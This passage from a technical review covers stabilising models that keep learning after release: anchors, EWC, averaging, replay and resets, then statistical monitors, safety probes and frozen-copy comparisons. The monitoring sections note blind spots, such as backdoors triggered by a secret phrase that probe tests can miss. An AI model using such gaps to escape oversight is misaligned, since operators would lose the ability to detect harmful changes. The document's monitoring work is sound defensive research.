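The update removes a fraction ηλ of the displacement and adds a step of length η‖gₜ‖. Suppose that no gradient is longer than G and that ηλ is at most 1. The displacement dₜ then satisfies dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηλ)dₜ + ηG. Starting from zero, this gives

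dₜ ≤ (G/λ)(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)

which never exceeds G/λ. The learning rate cancels out of the limit because a higher rate strengthens the push from the data and the pull of the anchor equally.

With G = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the displacement can reach 0.95 after 100 updates, 6.3 after 1,000 and almost 10 after 10,000. Without the anchor, it could reach 100 after 10,000 updates. At a rate of 0.001, the same distances take ten times as many updates, so the rate still limits the speed of change even when an anchor limits the distance. A very strong anchor needs a low rate, because the pull overshoots the released weights if ηλ is above 1 and the weights diverge if it is above 2.

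The limit holds only if the operator clips the data gradient before adding the penalty. Adam causes a further problem by rescaling the penalty's gradient, which the operator can avoid by applying the pull as a separate step after Adam's. If Adam moves each weight by about η per update, each weight can then move about 1/λ from its released value. Keeping every weight within 0.001 of that value would take λ = 1,000, which is stable at a learning rate of 0.00001.

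An anchor permanently reduces how much the model can learn. In the one-weight model with curvature μ, the weight settles a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the way from its released value to the new target. With λ = 0.1, it covers 91% of the distance when μ = 1 but only 9% when μ = 0.01. A uniform anchor therefore mainly blocks learning in flat directions, where μ is small.

### Weighting the anchor by importance

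A weighted anchor holds important weights tightly and lets the others move. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. As *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, EWC approximates what the old data imply about the weights with a quadratic around the old optimum. In its usual form, the penalty is

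(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Many programs estimate it as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers in the old data. Suppose the new data give two weights a constant gradient of 1, and λ = 0.1. A weight with importance 100 can move by 0.1, and one with importance 1 can move by 10. The learning rate η must now satisfy ηλFᵢ ≤ 1 for every weight, so the most important weight determines the maximum rate, which is 0.1 here.

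EWC needs a copy of the released weights and an importance value for each one. At two bytes per number, these take 280 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that the original method stores another set of importance values for every task, and that large values can slow later learning. Online EWC keeps one running estimate but moves the anchor to the latest weights after each task. This saves storage but no longer limits the model's total displacement, since ten tasks that each move the model by 1 can together move it by 10.

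Importance values can require almost no extra computation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) takes them from the average squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep, and reports that they worked significantly better than a uniform anchor.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces a serious flaw in EWC to the size of the gradients. Examples that the model already fits well have tiny gradients, so they barely contribute to the importance values. In a two-way choice, an example that the model gets right with 99% probability counts 1/2,500 as much as one at 50%, other things being equal. EWC would therefore do little to protect the weights behind a model's firm refusal of a dangerous request.

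Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the model's output. It also reduces the influence of bad data. When 5% of the labels for a small network were wrong, those examples supplied 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% under the new method. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, the new method was 2.0 points more accurate than EWC at the end, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. The two did about equally well on a set of language tasks. Both methods calculate importance once, at the old weights, so the values become outdated as the weights change. Averaging can also understate the importance of weights that matter for only a few kinds of input.

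*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) updates the importance values for fast weights as a moving average over chunks of input. *EVA-0* (2026) uses an anchor more loosely. It tries small changes towards and away from the anchor and favours the direction that better fits the current input, so a misleading proxy loss could still move the model away from the anchor.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested anchors on streams long enough to expose slow failures. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), blends pairs of image corruptions that gradually replace one another. Each stream has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates at their batch size of 64. They adjusted the easy, medium and hard versions so that an unadapted ResNet-50 classifier has an accuracy of about 34%, 17% and 2%.

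On the medium version, ETA, which minimises entropy on selected images, averaged 1.1% accuracy. EATA, the same method with an anchor, averaged 35.4%. On a shorter benchmark, where ETA did not collapse, the anchor lowered accuracy by two points. The anchor also failed on a different network, a vision transformer. There, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium version, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and strengthening the anchor did not help.

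### Averaged weights and random restoration

Instead of pulling on the weights that are learning, an operator can serve users a slowly changing average of them:

θ̄ₜ = βθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

In an exponential moving average of the weights with decay β, the influence of any past version halves every ln 2/(−ln β) updates, or about 0.69/(1 − β). With β = 0.999, the half-life is 693 updates. If a bad update moves the weights by 1 unit and the next update reverses it, the average moves by 0.001. If the weights stay at the bad position, the average covers half the distance in 693 updates. Averaging therefore filters out brief errors but only delays lasting ones. It also delays useful learning. When the weights move steadily, the served copy is about 1,000 updates behind.

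Many adaptive systems also train the faster model (the student) on the predictions of the averaged copy (the teacher). Sójka and colleagues show that this becomes unstable because the student's errors enter the teacher, which then produces worse targets for the student. With β = 0.999, the released weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and 0.005% after 10,000.

They tested this with a loss that rewards the student only for agreeing with the teacher. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 27.3% over one pass, compared with 18.0% without adaptation, but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes. With a teacher frozen at the released weights, accuracy was 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. Slowing the teacher's averaging tenfold, to β = 0.9999, delayed the decline. With CoTTA, the slower teacher beat a frozen one over 20 passes but was well below it by 100 passes.

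CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their released values at every update. A weight goes about 1,000 updates between restorations on average, so under a constant gradient g its average displacement is about 1,000ηg. Unlike an anchor's limit, this distance grows with the learning rate. About 0.7% of the weights go 5,000 updates without a restoration. In the CCC tests by Press and colleagues, CoTTA's average accuracy was 14.9%, 7.7% and 1.1% on the three versions, lower than the unadapted model's on all three.

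### Replay as a continuing control

Replay protects the model's behaviour on old examples, however much its weights change. It permits higher learning rates and can continue for as long as the model keeps learning. If old examples make up a fraction r of each batch, processing the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − r) times as much computation. Computation rises by 25% when r is 0.2 and doubles when r is 0.5.

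The stored set can be small. GeRe, a replay method by Zhang and colleagues, reuses about 1,000 general texts for every later task and puts a fixed share of them in every batch, so no update depends on new data alone. It also records the released model's internal activations on these texts and penalises the updated model when its activations leave the same broad ranges. If each text has 1,000 tokens and the last layer has 4,096 activations per token, the record takes about 8 GB at two bytes per number. Storing only whether each activation is high, low or in between cuts this to about 1 GB.

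A model can also generate its own replay data, which helps when an operator cannot keep customers' inputs. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. Before each new set, a frozen copy of the latest model generated 300 texts, and the model then trained on a batch of these texts alongside every batch of new examples.

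After all 100 sets, ordinary fine-tuning retained 1.2% of the answers, averaged over three datasets. Replay added between 9.5 and 19.3 percentage points, averaged over combinations with other methods. The best overall method, which retained 34.9%, combined replay with a weighted anchor, a penalty for changing predictions on the new inputs, and a fresh pair of LoRA matrices for each set. Retention of a set halved after the model learned one or two more sets without protection, or 19 to 32 more with the best method, but it kept falling even then. The model also lost general ability in mathematics and knowledge under every method.

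Self-generated replay trains the model only on what its latest version can still produce, including its mistakes. Replaying text from the released model avoids this problem, but it cannot protect anything the model learned after release.

### Resets after each input and at fixed intervals

Restoring the released weights removes all accumulated error at once. Adapt-and-reset does this after every input, which limits displacement to ηG times the number of steps per input. The updates can still ruin a single answer, as the fixed learning rate did with Llama 3.3, and nothing the model learns from one input carries over to the next.

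A system that resets every T updates can carry learning from one input to the next between resets, and its displacement never exceeds ηGT. Press and colleagues' RDumb is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 updates. It scored 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% on the three versions of CCC, compared with 48.2%, 35.4% and 8.7% for EATA, the best earlier method. RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On new corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen.

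Press and colleagues chose the interval on four corruptions that they kept out of the main tests:

| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

A simple model explains the shape of these results. Suppose each reset costs a total of R points of accuracy, summed over the updates needed to relearn, and that accuracy then falls by c points per update. The average loss is

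R/T + cT/2

which is smallest at T = √(2R/c). Choosing R = 750 and c = 0.0015 to fit the table puts the best interval at 1,000. The formula then predicts accuracy 4.6 points below the best at 125 updates and 0.4 below at 2,000, close to the measured gaps of 4.6 and 0.3.

Late resets did little harm in this test because ETA deteriorated slowly. On the medium version of CCC, never resetting reduced accuracy from 38.9% to 1.1%. The best interval also depends on the learning rate. If doubling the rate halves the performance lost to relearning after each reset and doubles the speed of deterioration, the best interval halves. An operator who raises the rate should therefore test shorter intervals.

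### Resets triggered by a drift signal

A fixed schedule may reset a healthy model or leave a failing one running. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the schedule with a drift signal. The system tracks the running mean m and standard deviation s of the prediction entropy H, and resets when

|H − m|/s > k

If entropy has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and k = 2.5, the method resets the model when entropy falls below 0.75 or rises above 1.25. A second version applies the same rule to the KL divergence between current predictions and a reference distribution. In either version, the reset can be full or soft. A soft reset replaces the weights with a mixture of the current and released ones.

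Mishra tested the variants on nine medium-difficulty CCC streams of one million images each. The table shows accuracy (%) by how fast the corruptions changed.

| Method | Fast | Intermediate | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.84 | 17.22 | 17.47 | 16.84 |
| RDumb, fixed interval | 37.41 | 42.71 | 44.71 | 41.61 |
| Entropy signal, full reset | 43.13 | 44.25 | 45.22 | 44.20 |
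| KL signal, full reset | 42.68 | 43.53 | 45.03 | 43.75 |
| Entropy signal, soft reset | 40.16 | 40.59 | 44.28 | 41.67 |
| KL signal, soft reset | 43.35 | 37.77 | 43.82 | 41.65 |

Full resets with the entropy signal scored 5.7 points higher than RDumb when the corruptions changed fast, but only 0.5 points higher when they changed slowly. On average, soft resets barely improved on RDumb's fixed schedule. Accuracy also depended on the threshold, k. It was 44.2% at k = 2.5, compared with 43.5% at k = 2, where resets interrupted useful learning, and 42.8% at k = 3, where harmful changes had longer to build up. Mishra warns that other data may need different thresholds.

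These signals respond to unusual predictions, which are not always harmful. Entropy can jump when fog changes to snow, even if the model is still performing well. A slow collapse could go unnoticed because the running mean falls with it. Monitoring the size of the weights is no more reliable, since Press and colleagues found that it grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset part of the model when a batch's predictions concentrate on fewer classes than the running average since the last reset, which is a more direct sign of collapse. They restore only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and include more layers when the concentration is worse. A weighted anchor then pulls important weights towards an average of their earlier adapted values.

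They added this method to ROID, which mixes some of the released weights back into the model as it adapts. On the hard version of CCC, this raised accuracy from 12.48% to 22.21%, while adding RDumb's fixed resets raised it to 15.41%. Average accuracy across the three versions was 38.3%, but it fell to 35.9% when they replaced the trigger with a fixed interval of 20,000 updates, and to 35.4% when they reset every layer.

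Full resets also discard knowledge that could be useful later. When Lim and colleagues repeated four difficult corruptions 20 times, ROID with fixed resets scored 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last. With selective resets, it improved from 35.7% to 43.0%. In another test, lowering the trigger threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more false alarms. False alarms probably do less harm when a reset preserves most of what the network has learned.

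### Claims of stability without resets

Researchers claim that some recent methods stay stable without regular resets. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEGA, which adapts to one image at a time. It erases parts of each image and measures how much the prediction entropy changes. On ImageNet-C, SEGA's error rate was 37.1%, compared with 40.8% for RDumb and 55.8% without adaptation, but it took about 2.6 times as long as RDumb.

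SEGA's results are evidence for triggered resets. It avoids periodic resets but restores the released weights when its average sensitivity to erasing exceeds seven times the lowest value so far. Without this rule, its error rate rose to 49.0% on ImageNet-C and from 10.8% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted model's error rate was 28.2%.

The frozen teacher is a better example of stability without resets. Sójka and colleagues applied it to AdaContrast and repeated ImageNet-C 20 times. Accuracy was 40.4% at the usual learning rate, 36.3% at ten times that rate and 32.7% at 50 times, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. However, a frozen teacher can reduce the accuracy of a method that already works, as it did with CoTTA, which fell from 52.8% to 35.4% at the usual rate. Averaged over five long benchmarks, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher scored lower than RDumb with batches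 of 64 images (50.4% against 53.3%) but higher with batches of ten (48.8% against 46.2%).

The short stream on which Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse would have ended before RDumb's first reset.

### Choosing and combining controls

The controls limit different things, so the right choice depends on which failure the operator most needs to prevent.

| Control | What it bounds | Cost in plasticity | How it fails |
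|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform anchor | Displacement, at G/λ | The model never fully reaches a new target | Collapse can happen within the limit |
| Weighted anchor | Each weight's displacement, at G/(λFᵢ) | Low, unless the new task needs important weights | Importance values miss rare abilities or become outdated |
| Averaged weights | Speed of change in the served copy | Useful learning arrives about 1/(1 − β) updates late | The average follows lasting errors |
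| Frozen teacher | No distance, but the teacher cannot deteriorate | The model may adapt less to large changes | The teacher's targets may be poor for very different data |
| Random restoration | Average time before a weight returns to its released value | Constant loss of recent learning | Too weak at high learning rates |
| Replay | No distance, but it discourages loss on replayed examples | Part of each batch goes to old data | Abilities missing from the replay set can disappear |
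| Reset every T updates | Displacement, at ηGT | Relearning after each reset | The model can collapse before the next reset |
| Triggered reset | Nothing, if the signal fails | Usually less relearning | Missed or false alarms |

An operator can combine a reset trigger with a maximum interval between resets, so that the limit of ηGT still holds if the signal fails. Replay between resets protects known abilities, and an anchor slows the build-up of displacement.

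Full resets have the further advantage of returning the model to the exact weights that testers examined before release, while a soft or selective reset creates a mixture that nobody has tested. In a steadily changing environment, however, the release weights become outdated, so the operator needs to test and approve newer versions from time to time and reset to the latest approved one.

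## Monitoring a model that keeps changing

A triggered reset depends on a reliable signal, and so does an operator's decision to pause learning or return to an approved version. Frequent checks increase the chance of a false alarm, and many systems receive few correct answers to check their outputs against.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the operator runs it once, on a sample size chosen in advance. If the operator instead repeats a two-sided test on all the data so far each time a new batch arrives, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. This chance keeps rising towards 100%, because the test's margin shrinks as data accumulate and random variation eventually crosses it.

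In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tested an ordinary lower bound on simulated data. When they checked it once, it was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that stays valid however often the operator looks. If Rₜ is the true value at update t, a lower confidence sequence L₁, L₂, … satisfies

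P(Lₜ ≤ Rₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary confidence bound makes this promise for only one value of t.

The stronger guarantee requires a wider margin. A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the allowed error δ among the checks, giving check t a share of 6δ/(π²t²). With δ = 0.05 and one new example per check, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.3 percentage points after 1,000 examples, compared with 3.9 points for a single planned check. Newer methods give narrower margins because they account for the overlap between successive checks.

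### An alarm for rising error

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to detect a harmful rise in error. Before release, the operator measures the model's error on labelled examples and calculates an upper bound U₀ on its true value. During use, the operator tracks the running error

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t

where Rₖ is the expected error at update k. The alarm fires when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

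Here Lₜ is the lower confidence bound on the running error, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. If U₀ has a probability δ_S of being too low and the sequence Lₜ has a probability δ_T of ever being too high, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 labelled examples wrong before release. With δ_S = 0.025, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.3 points, so U₀ is 14.3%. A tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm threshold at 19.3%, nearly twice the measured error. With 10,000 labelled examples and the same error rate, the threshold would be 16.4%. Collecting more labels before release therefore makes the alarm more sensitive.

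The rule does not raise an alarm for changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only one alteration, moving the digits within the image, consistently triggered the alarm, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

The guarantee holds no matter how the environment changes, but it requires independent examples, an error measure with a fixed range, and correct answers, which can arrive late.

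### Monitoring without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) extends the rule to classifiers that keep changing and receive no labels. The method compares the running error of the successive adapted models with the original model's error. It replaces the unknown errors with each model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its top class.

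The monitor flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold λ. It then estimates a minimum for the error rate:

running error ≥ average share of live inputs flagged − share of original inputs flagged but correct

For example, if the monitor has flagged 30% of live inputs and 8% of the original inputs were flagged but correct, the estimated minimum is 22%. The monitor applies a confidence sequence to this estimate and compares the result with U₀ + ε as before.

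The minimum is valid only if uncertainty remains a good enough guide to error. Suppose that 12% of live inputs are now flagged but correct, up from 8% on the original data, so that only 18% are flagged and wrong. The minimum of 22% still holds if at least another 4% are unflagged but wrong. In general, the average share flagged but correct must not exceed its original value plus the average share unflagged but wrong. An operator cannot check this condition without labels for the live inputs.

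Adaptation also changes what a given level of uncertainty means. Tent, for example, tends to make the model more confident. After every update, the monitor therefore runs the new model on the labelled original examples and chooses the value of λ that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. With 1,000 examples and live batches of 32 images, the monitor processes about 31 extra images for each live one. Using only 100 examples made little difference in the tests, apart from a slight delay when the data changed gradually.

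Schirmer and colleagues tested Tent, CoTTA and two other adaptation methods with a tolerance of 0.05, a false-alarm budget of 0.2 and 1,000 calibration examples. On ImageNet photographs with the most severe level of noise, the alarm fired in fewer than 25 updates for every method. It did not fire on unaltered photographs or on satellite images where the error rose gradually but stayed below the threshold. A simpler monitor that treated the uncertainty itself as the error rate worked much worse. It raised a false alarm for CoTTA on unaltered photographs and missed the rise in error on a set of school portraits.

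The assumption about uncertainty held in most of these tests, apart from small violations early in some streams. It failed throughout for the unadapted model under severe noise, probably because a model that never changes also keeps the same threshold. For methods that adapt only a model's last layer, uncertainty varied too little between inputs for the monitor to detect severe shifts. Measuring each input's distance from the nearest class worked better.

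### Detecting a collapse

In a test by Schirmer and colleagues, a monitor that relies on a model's own uncertainty detected the model's collapse, even though a collapsed classifier can be very confident. They ran Tent at a learning rate of 0.1 on images with the mildest level of noise, and raised the tolerance to 0.2 so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. After a few updates, the model assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm fired shortly afterwards. At a suitable learning rate, the predictions remained varied and the alarm did not fire.

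The recalibration step probably explains this success. A model that gives the same answer to everything gets nearly all the labelled calibration examples wrong. The best threshold then flags almost every input, however confident the model is. If this explanation is right, the monitor works only when the collapse also shows up on the original data. It could miss a model that still does well on those examples but gives confident wrong answers to new kinds of input.

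The experiment also tested a collapse near the start of the stream, when a running average responds quickly, so it gives little evidence about a model that fails after months of good performance.

### Adding a few labels

Checking even a small share of answers by hand removes the need for the untestable assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to generate synthetic labels for the remaining inputs, and corrects that model's bias using the true labels. Suppose the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 20% on the unchecked inputs. On the checked inputs, they imply 18% but the true rate is 23%, so they underestimate it by 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 20% + 5% = 25%. A poor second model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

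In their tests, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. As noise in a stream of images gradually increased, the classifier's running error crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free monitor never raised an alarm. The classifier in this test did not adapt. Schirmer and colleagues found their assumption hardest to satisfy in that setting, so the comparison may understate how well the label-free monitor works on adapting models.

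For a language model that began to receive harder questions, the running error crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with both true and synthetic labels, and at about step 530 with true labels alone. Using a stronger second model, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to about step 450. Most of the delay remained, so adding synthetic labels to a small supply of true ones helped only modestly.

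### Running averages, windows and change points

The running error includes every update since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance can hide a sudden failure. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 10,000 updates and then jumps to 90%. After n more updates, the running error has risen by

0.8n/(10,000 + n)

This takes about 667 updates to reach 0.05. If the model gives one answer per update, about 600 of those answers are wrong. The average would take about 1,300 updates to reach the 19.3% threshold from the earlier example, and the lower confidence bound would take longer. If the failure came after 100,000 good updates, all these delays would be ten times as long.

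Restarting the monitor is a simple remedy. If it restarts every 1,000 updates, the same jump raises the average by 0.05 within 67 updates. The false-alarm guarantee then applies to each run separately, so the operator should expect occasional false alarms over a long deployment.

A moving window, which averages only the latest results, also responds faster. With a window of 200 updates, the jump raises the average by 5 points after 13 updates. But with one labelled answer per update, random variation gives that average a standard error of 2.1 points, so it will sometimes rise by 5 points when nothing is wrong. Requiring a rise of 10 points makes false alarms much rarer and still detects the jump after 25 updates. The operator should compare the window with the error at release rather than with the previous window, or a slow decline could pass unnoticed.

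A change-point test looks for a change that could have started at any time. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a general way to build one by starting a new sequential test at every update and raising an alarm when any of the tests fires. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ updates, or 1,000 updates when δ = 0.001. Unlike the original rule, a change-point test will eventually raise a false alarm, but a long history of good results does not delay its detection of a change.

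The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this with a single running score:

S ← max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and k is an allowance for normal errors. If k = 0.3, the score falls by an average of 0.2 per update when the error rate is 10%, until it settles near zero. When the error rate is 90%, the score rises by an average of 0.6 per update. An alarm at S = 4 would detect a jump from 10% to 90% in about seven updates, while false alarms would be at least 20,000 updates apart on average if errors are independent. The same settings could take a very long time to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, because the score would still tend to fall. To catch smaller changes, an operator can run a second test with a smaller allowance and a higher alarm level.

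### Betting on changes in uncertainty

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) tests whether the entropy of an adapted classifier's predictions still follows its original distribution. For each new input, the system calculates a rank u, the share of original inputs with lower entropy. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.

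The test works like a betting game. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates this wealth after every input:

W ← W · (1 + s(u − 0.5))

The bet s, a number between −2 and 2, can depend only on earlier inputs. If the ranks are still evenly spread, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 on average, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For a 5% false-alarm limit, the alarm fires when the wealth reaches 20.

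If every rank were 0.7 and s were 1, each input would multiply the wealth by 1.2, and the alarm would fire after 17 inputs. A collapse towards certainty would push the ranks close to 0. With s = −1, each input would then multiply the wealth by nearly 1.5, and the alarm would fire after about eight inputs.

The test detects changes in uncertainty, which may be harmless. Bar and colleagues report that it can detect even a mild change in brightness and may also respond when the mix of classes changes. The test can also miss harmful changes, because the bet depends only on whether ranks tend to be above or below 0.5. For example, a model that becomes overconfident on half its inputs and more uncertain on the other half may not trigger it.

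Adaptation can also weaken the signal. Bar and colleagues' method updates the model to bring its entropy back towards the original distribution, which gradually limits the growth in wealth. This is welcome if accuracy has also recovered, but a model can return to its original entropy distribution and still give wrong answers.

### False alarms from dependent data

All these guarantees rest on assumptions about how the data arrive, which a learning system can violate. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a betting test that compares each new error score with earlier ones. Its guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to score each one.

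In simulations where nothing harmful happened, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had its own independent values, which is consistent with its 5% limit. With overlapping values, it raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 runs. On real data, it raised an alarm in all 180 runs, while the guarantee would have allowed about 9. It also raised alarms on the errors of forecasting models that did not adapt, so adaptation was not the only cause.

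Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation with a fixed, correct model. It also reduced false alarms when the model was learning, but no proof covers that case. Operators of other systems can take a similar precaution by using one score per conversation or customer instead of counting every related reply as new evidence.

Running several monitors increases the chance of a false alarm. If eight monitors each have a 5% limit on false alarms, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm could be up to 40%. To keep that chance within 5%, the operator can give each monitor a limit of 0.625%.

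### Probe sets and safety tests

A probe set can reveal declines in performance that appear too rarely in live traffic to raise the running error. It should cover ordinary tasks, abilities that users rarely need, dangerous requests, and harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The operator must turn learning off while the probes run and keep the probes out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the test.

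Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply a betting test to such comparisons. The released and changed models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates every reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, bets on how the two models' scores will differ. After each prompt, the wealth changes by the factor

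(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the scores of the released and changed models. Dividing by exp(ε) prevents the wealth from growing, on average, when the two sets of scores differ by less than the tolerance ε.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to weaken their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance for change, their test detected even the version of Llama 3 8B closest to the original nearly 80% of the time. The test needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

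A tolerance of zero is often too strict, because even a change in the sampling settings alters a model's replies. Richter and colleagues therefore measured how much such a change affected toxicity scores and used the result, 0.0038, as the tolerance. The test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic version, fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately made more permissive.

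A fixed probe set makes it easy to see which answers have changed, but repeating the same prompts does not provide independent evidence about how the model answers new ones. For a betting test or confidence sequence, the operator should draw fresh prompts from a large pool at each check, and can also run a small fixed set.

The test can miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. It also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour. Programs can score toxicity fairly easily, but researchers still lack good measures of some important behaviours, including deception.

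### KL divergence and update sizes

KL divergence from the released model can reveal changes that no scoring program covers. The operator can measure it without labels, on probes and on a sample of live inputs. However, KL could rise because the model learned something useful, changed its wording or stopped refusing some requests, so someone has to read the replies that changed most.

The length of each update and the total displacement can be measured immediately with little extra computation. A sudden jump can be a sign of corrupted data, a software fault or a learning rate that is too high. Schirmer and colleagues note that earlier work used large gradients as a warning of failed adaptation. But updates can also be small because a model has failed. Once a classifier has collapsed into complete certainty, the gradient of its entropy is close to zero, so the updates almost stop.

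Bar and colleagues found that, on unaltered ImageNet photographs, other adaptation methods moved the weights further than their own method did, with almost no effect on accuracy. The extra movement tended to make the models' confidence scores less reliable, which would not have shown up if only accuracy had been checked.

| Monitor | What it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
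| Running error | Some correct answers | A lasting rise in average error | Sudden failure after a long good period, rare failures |
| Window or change-point test | Frequent correct answers | Sudden rises in error | Rises smaller than its settings allow for |
| Error estimated from uncertainty | Labelled original data | Severe shifts, collapse on original data | Confident errors on new kinds of input |
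| Betting test on entropy | Original entropy values | Changes in average uncertainty | Errors that leave uncertainty unchanged |
| Safety probes | Prompts and a scorer | Lost refusals, toxicity | Untested requests, backdoors |
| KL from the released model | Stored outputs or a frozen copy | Any change in outputs on tested inputs | Whether the change is harmful, and changes on other inputs |
| Update length and displacement | Current and released weights | Faulty or unusually large updates | Small changes with large effects |

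### Running a frozen copy alongside

A rising error rate does not reveal whether the environment has become harder or adaptation has damaged the model. To separate these causes, the operator can run a frozen copy of the released model on the same live inputs:

total rise in error = (frozen error now − original error) + (adapted error now − frozen error now)

The first bracket is the effect of environment drift on the released model, and the second is the effect of adaptation. Suppose the original error was 10% and the frozen copy's error is now 25%. If the adapted model's error is 18%, drift has added 15 percentage points and adaptation has removed 7 of them. If the adapted model's error is 32%, adaptation has added 7 points to the 15 from drift. The adapted model is worse than it was at release in both cases, but switching to the frozen copy would help only in the second.

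Comparing the adapting model with its frozen copy needs few labels. If a question has one correct answer and both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements affect the difference in error. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 inputs, labelling those 60 is enough to calculate the difference for the whole sample. Even without labels, the operator knows that adaptation has changed accuracy on that sample by at most 6 percentage points. Running the frozen copy on 5% of traffic adds roughly 5% to the computation used to answer users.

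Han and colleagues found that a frozen copy can also reveal a change that adaptation hides. They introduced a lasting change into five data streams and monitored forecasts from three frozen models, with and without a small adaptive layer that corrected the forecasts. Within 960 steps, a change-point test on the frozen models' errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs with the change and in none of the 45 matching runs without it. The same test never raised an alarm on the adapted forecasts' errors. The adaptive layer had compensated for the change within 96 steps, so those errors soon looked normal.

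This could be a success if the world has really changed, or a serious failure if a broken sensor is supplying false answers and the system has learned to predict them. Someone should therefore check the data when the frozen copy triggers an alarm.

When correct values arrived with realistic delays, the adapted forecasts were less accurate than those from the frozen models in 29 of 30 comparisons. Adaptation helped in 12 of 15 comparisons when the models had immediate access to the correct values, which a real forecaster would not have.

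Comparing the adapted model with a frozen copy gives little information about older abilities that live traffic no longer uses. The operator still needs the probe set for those, and any lasting decline on it must come from changes to the model or its software. In a long conversation, the frozen copy is also given earlier replies that the adapted model wrote, so the two may make the same mistakes. As the environment moves away from the release data, the frozen copy also becomes easier to beat, so beating it is weaker evidence that the adapted model is good enough.

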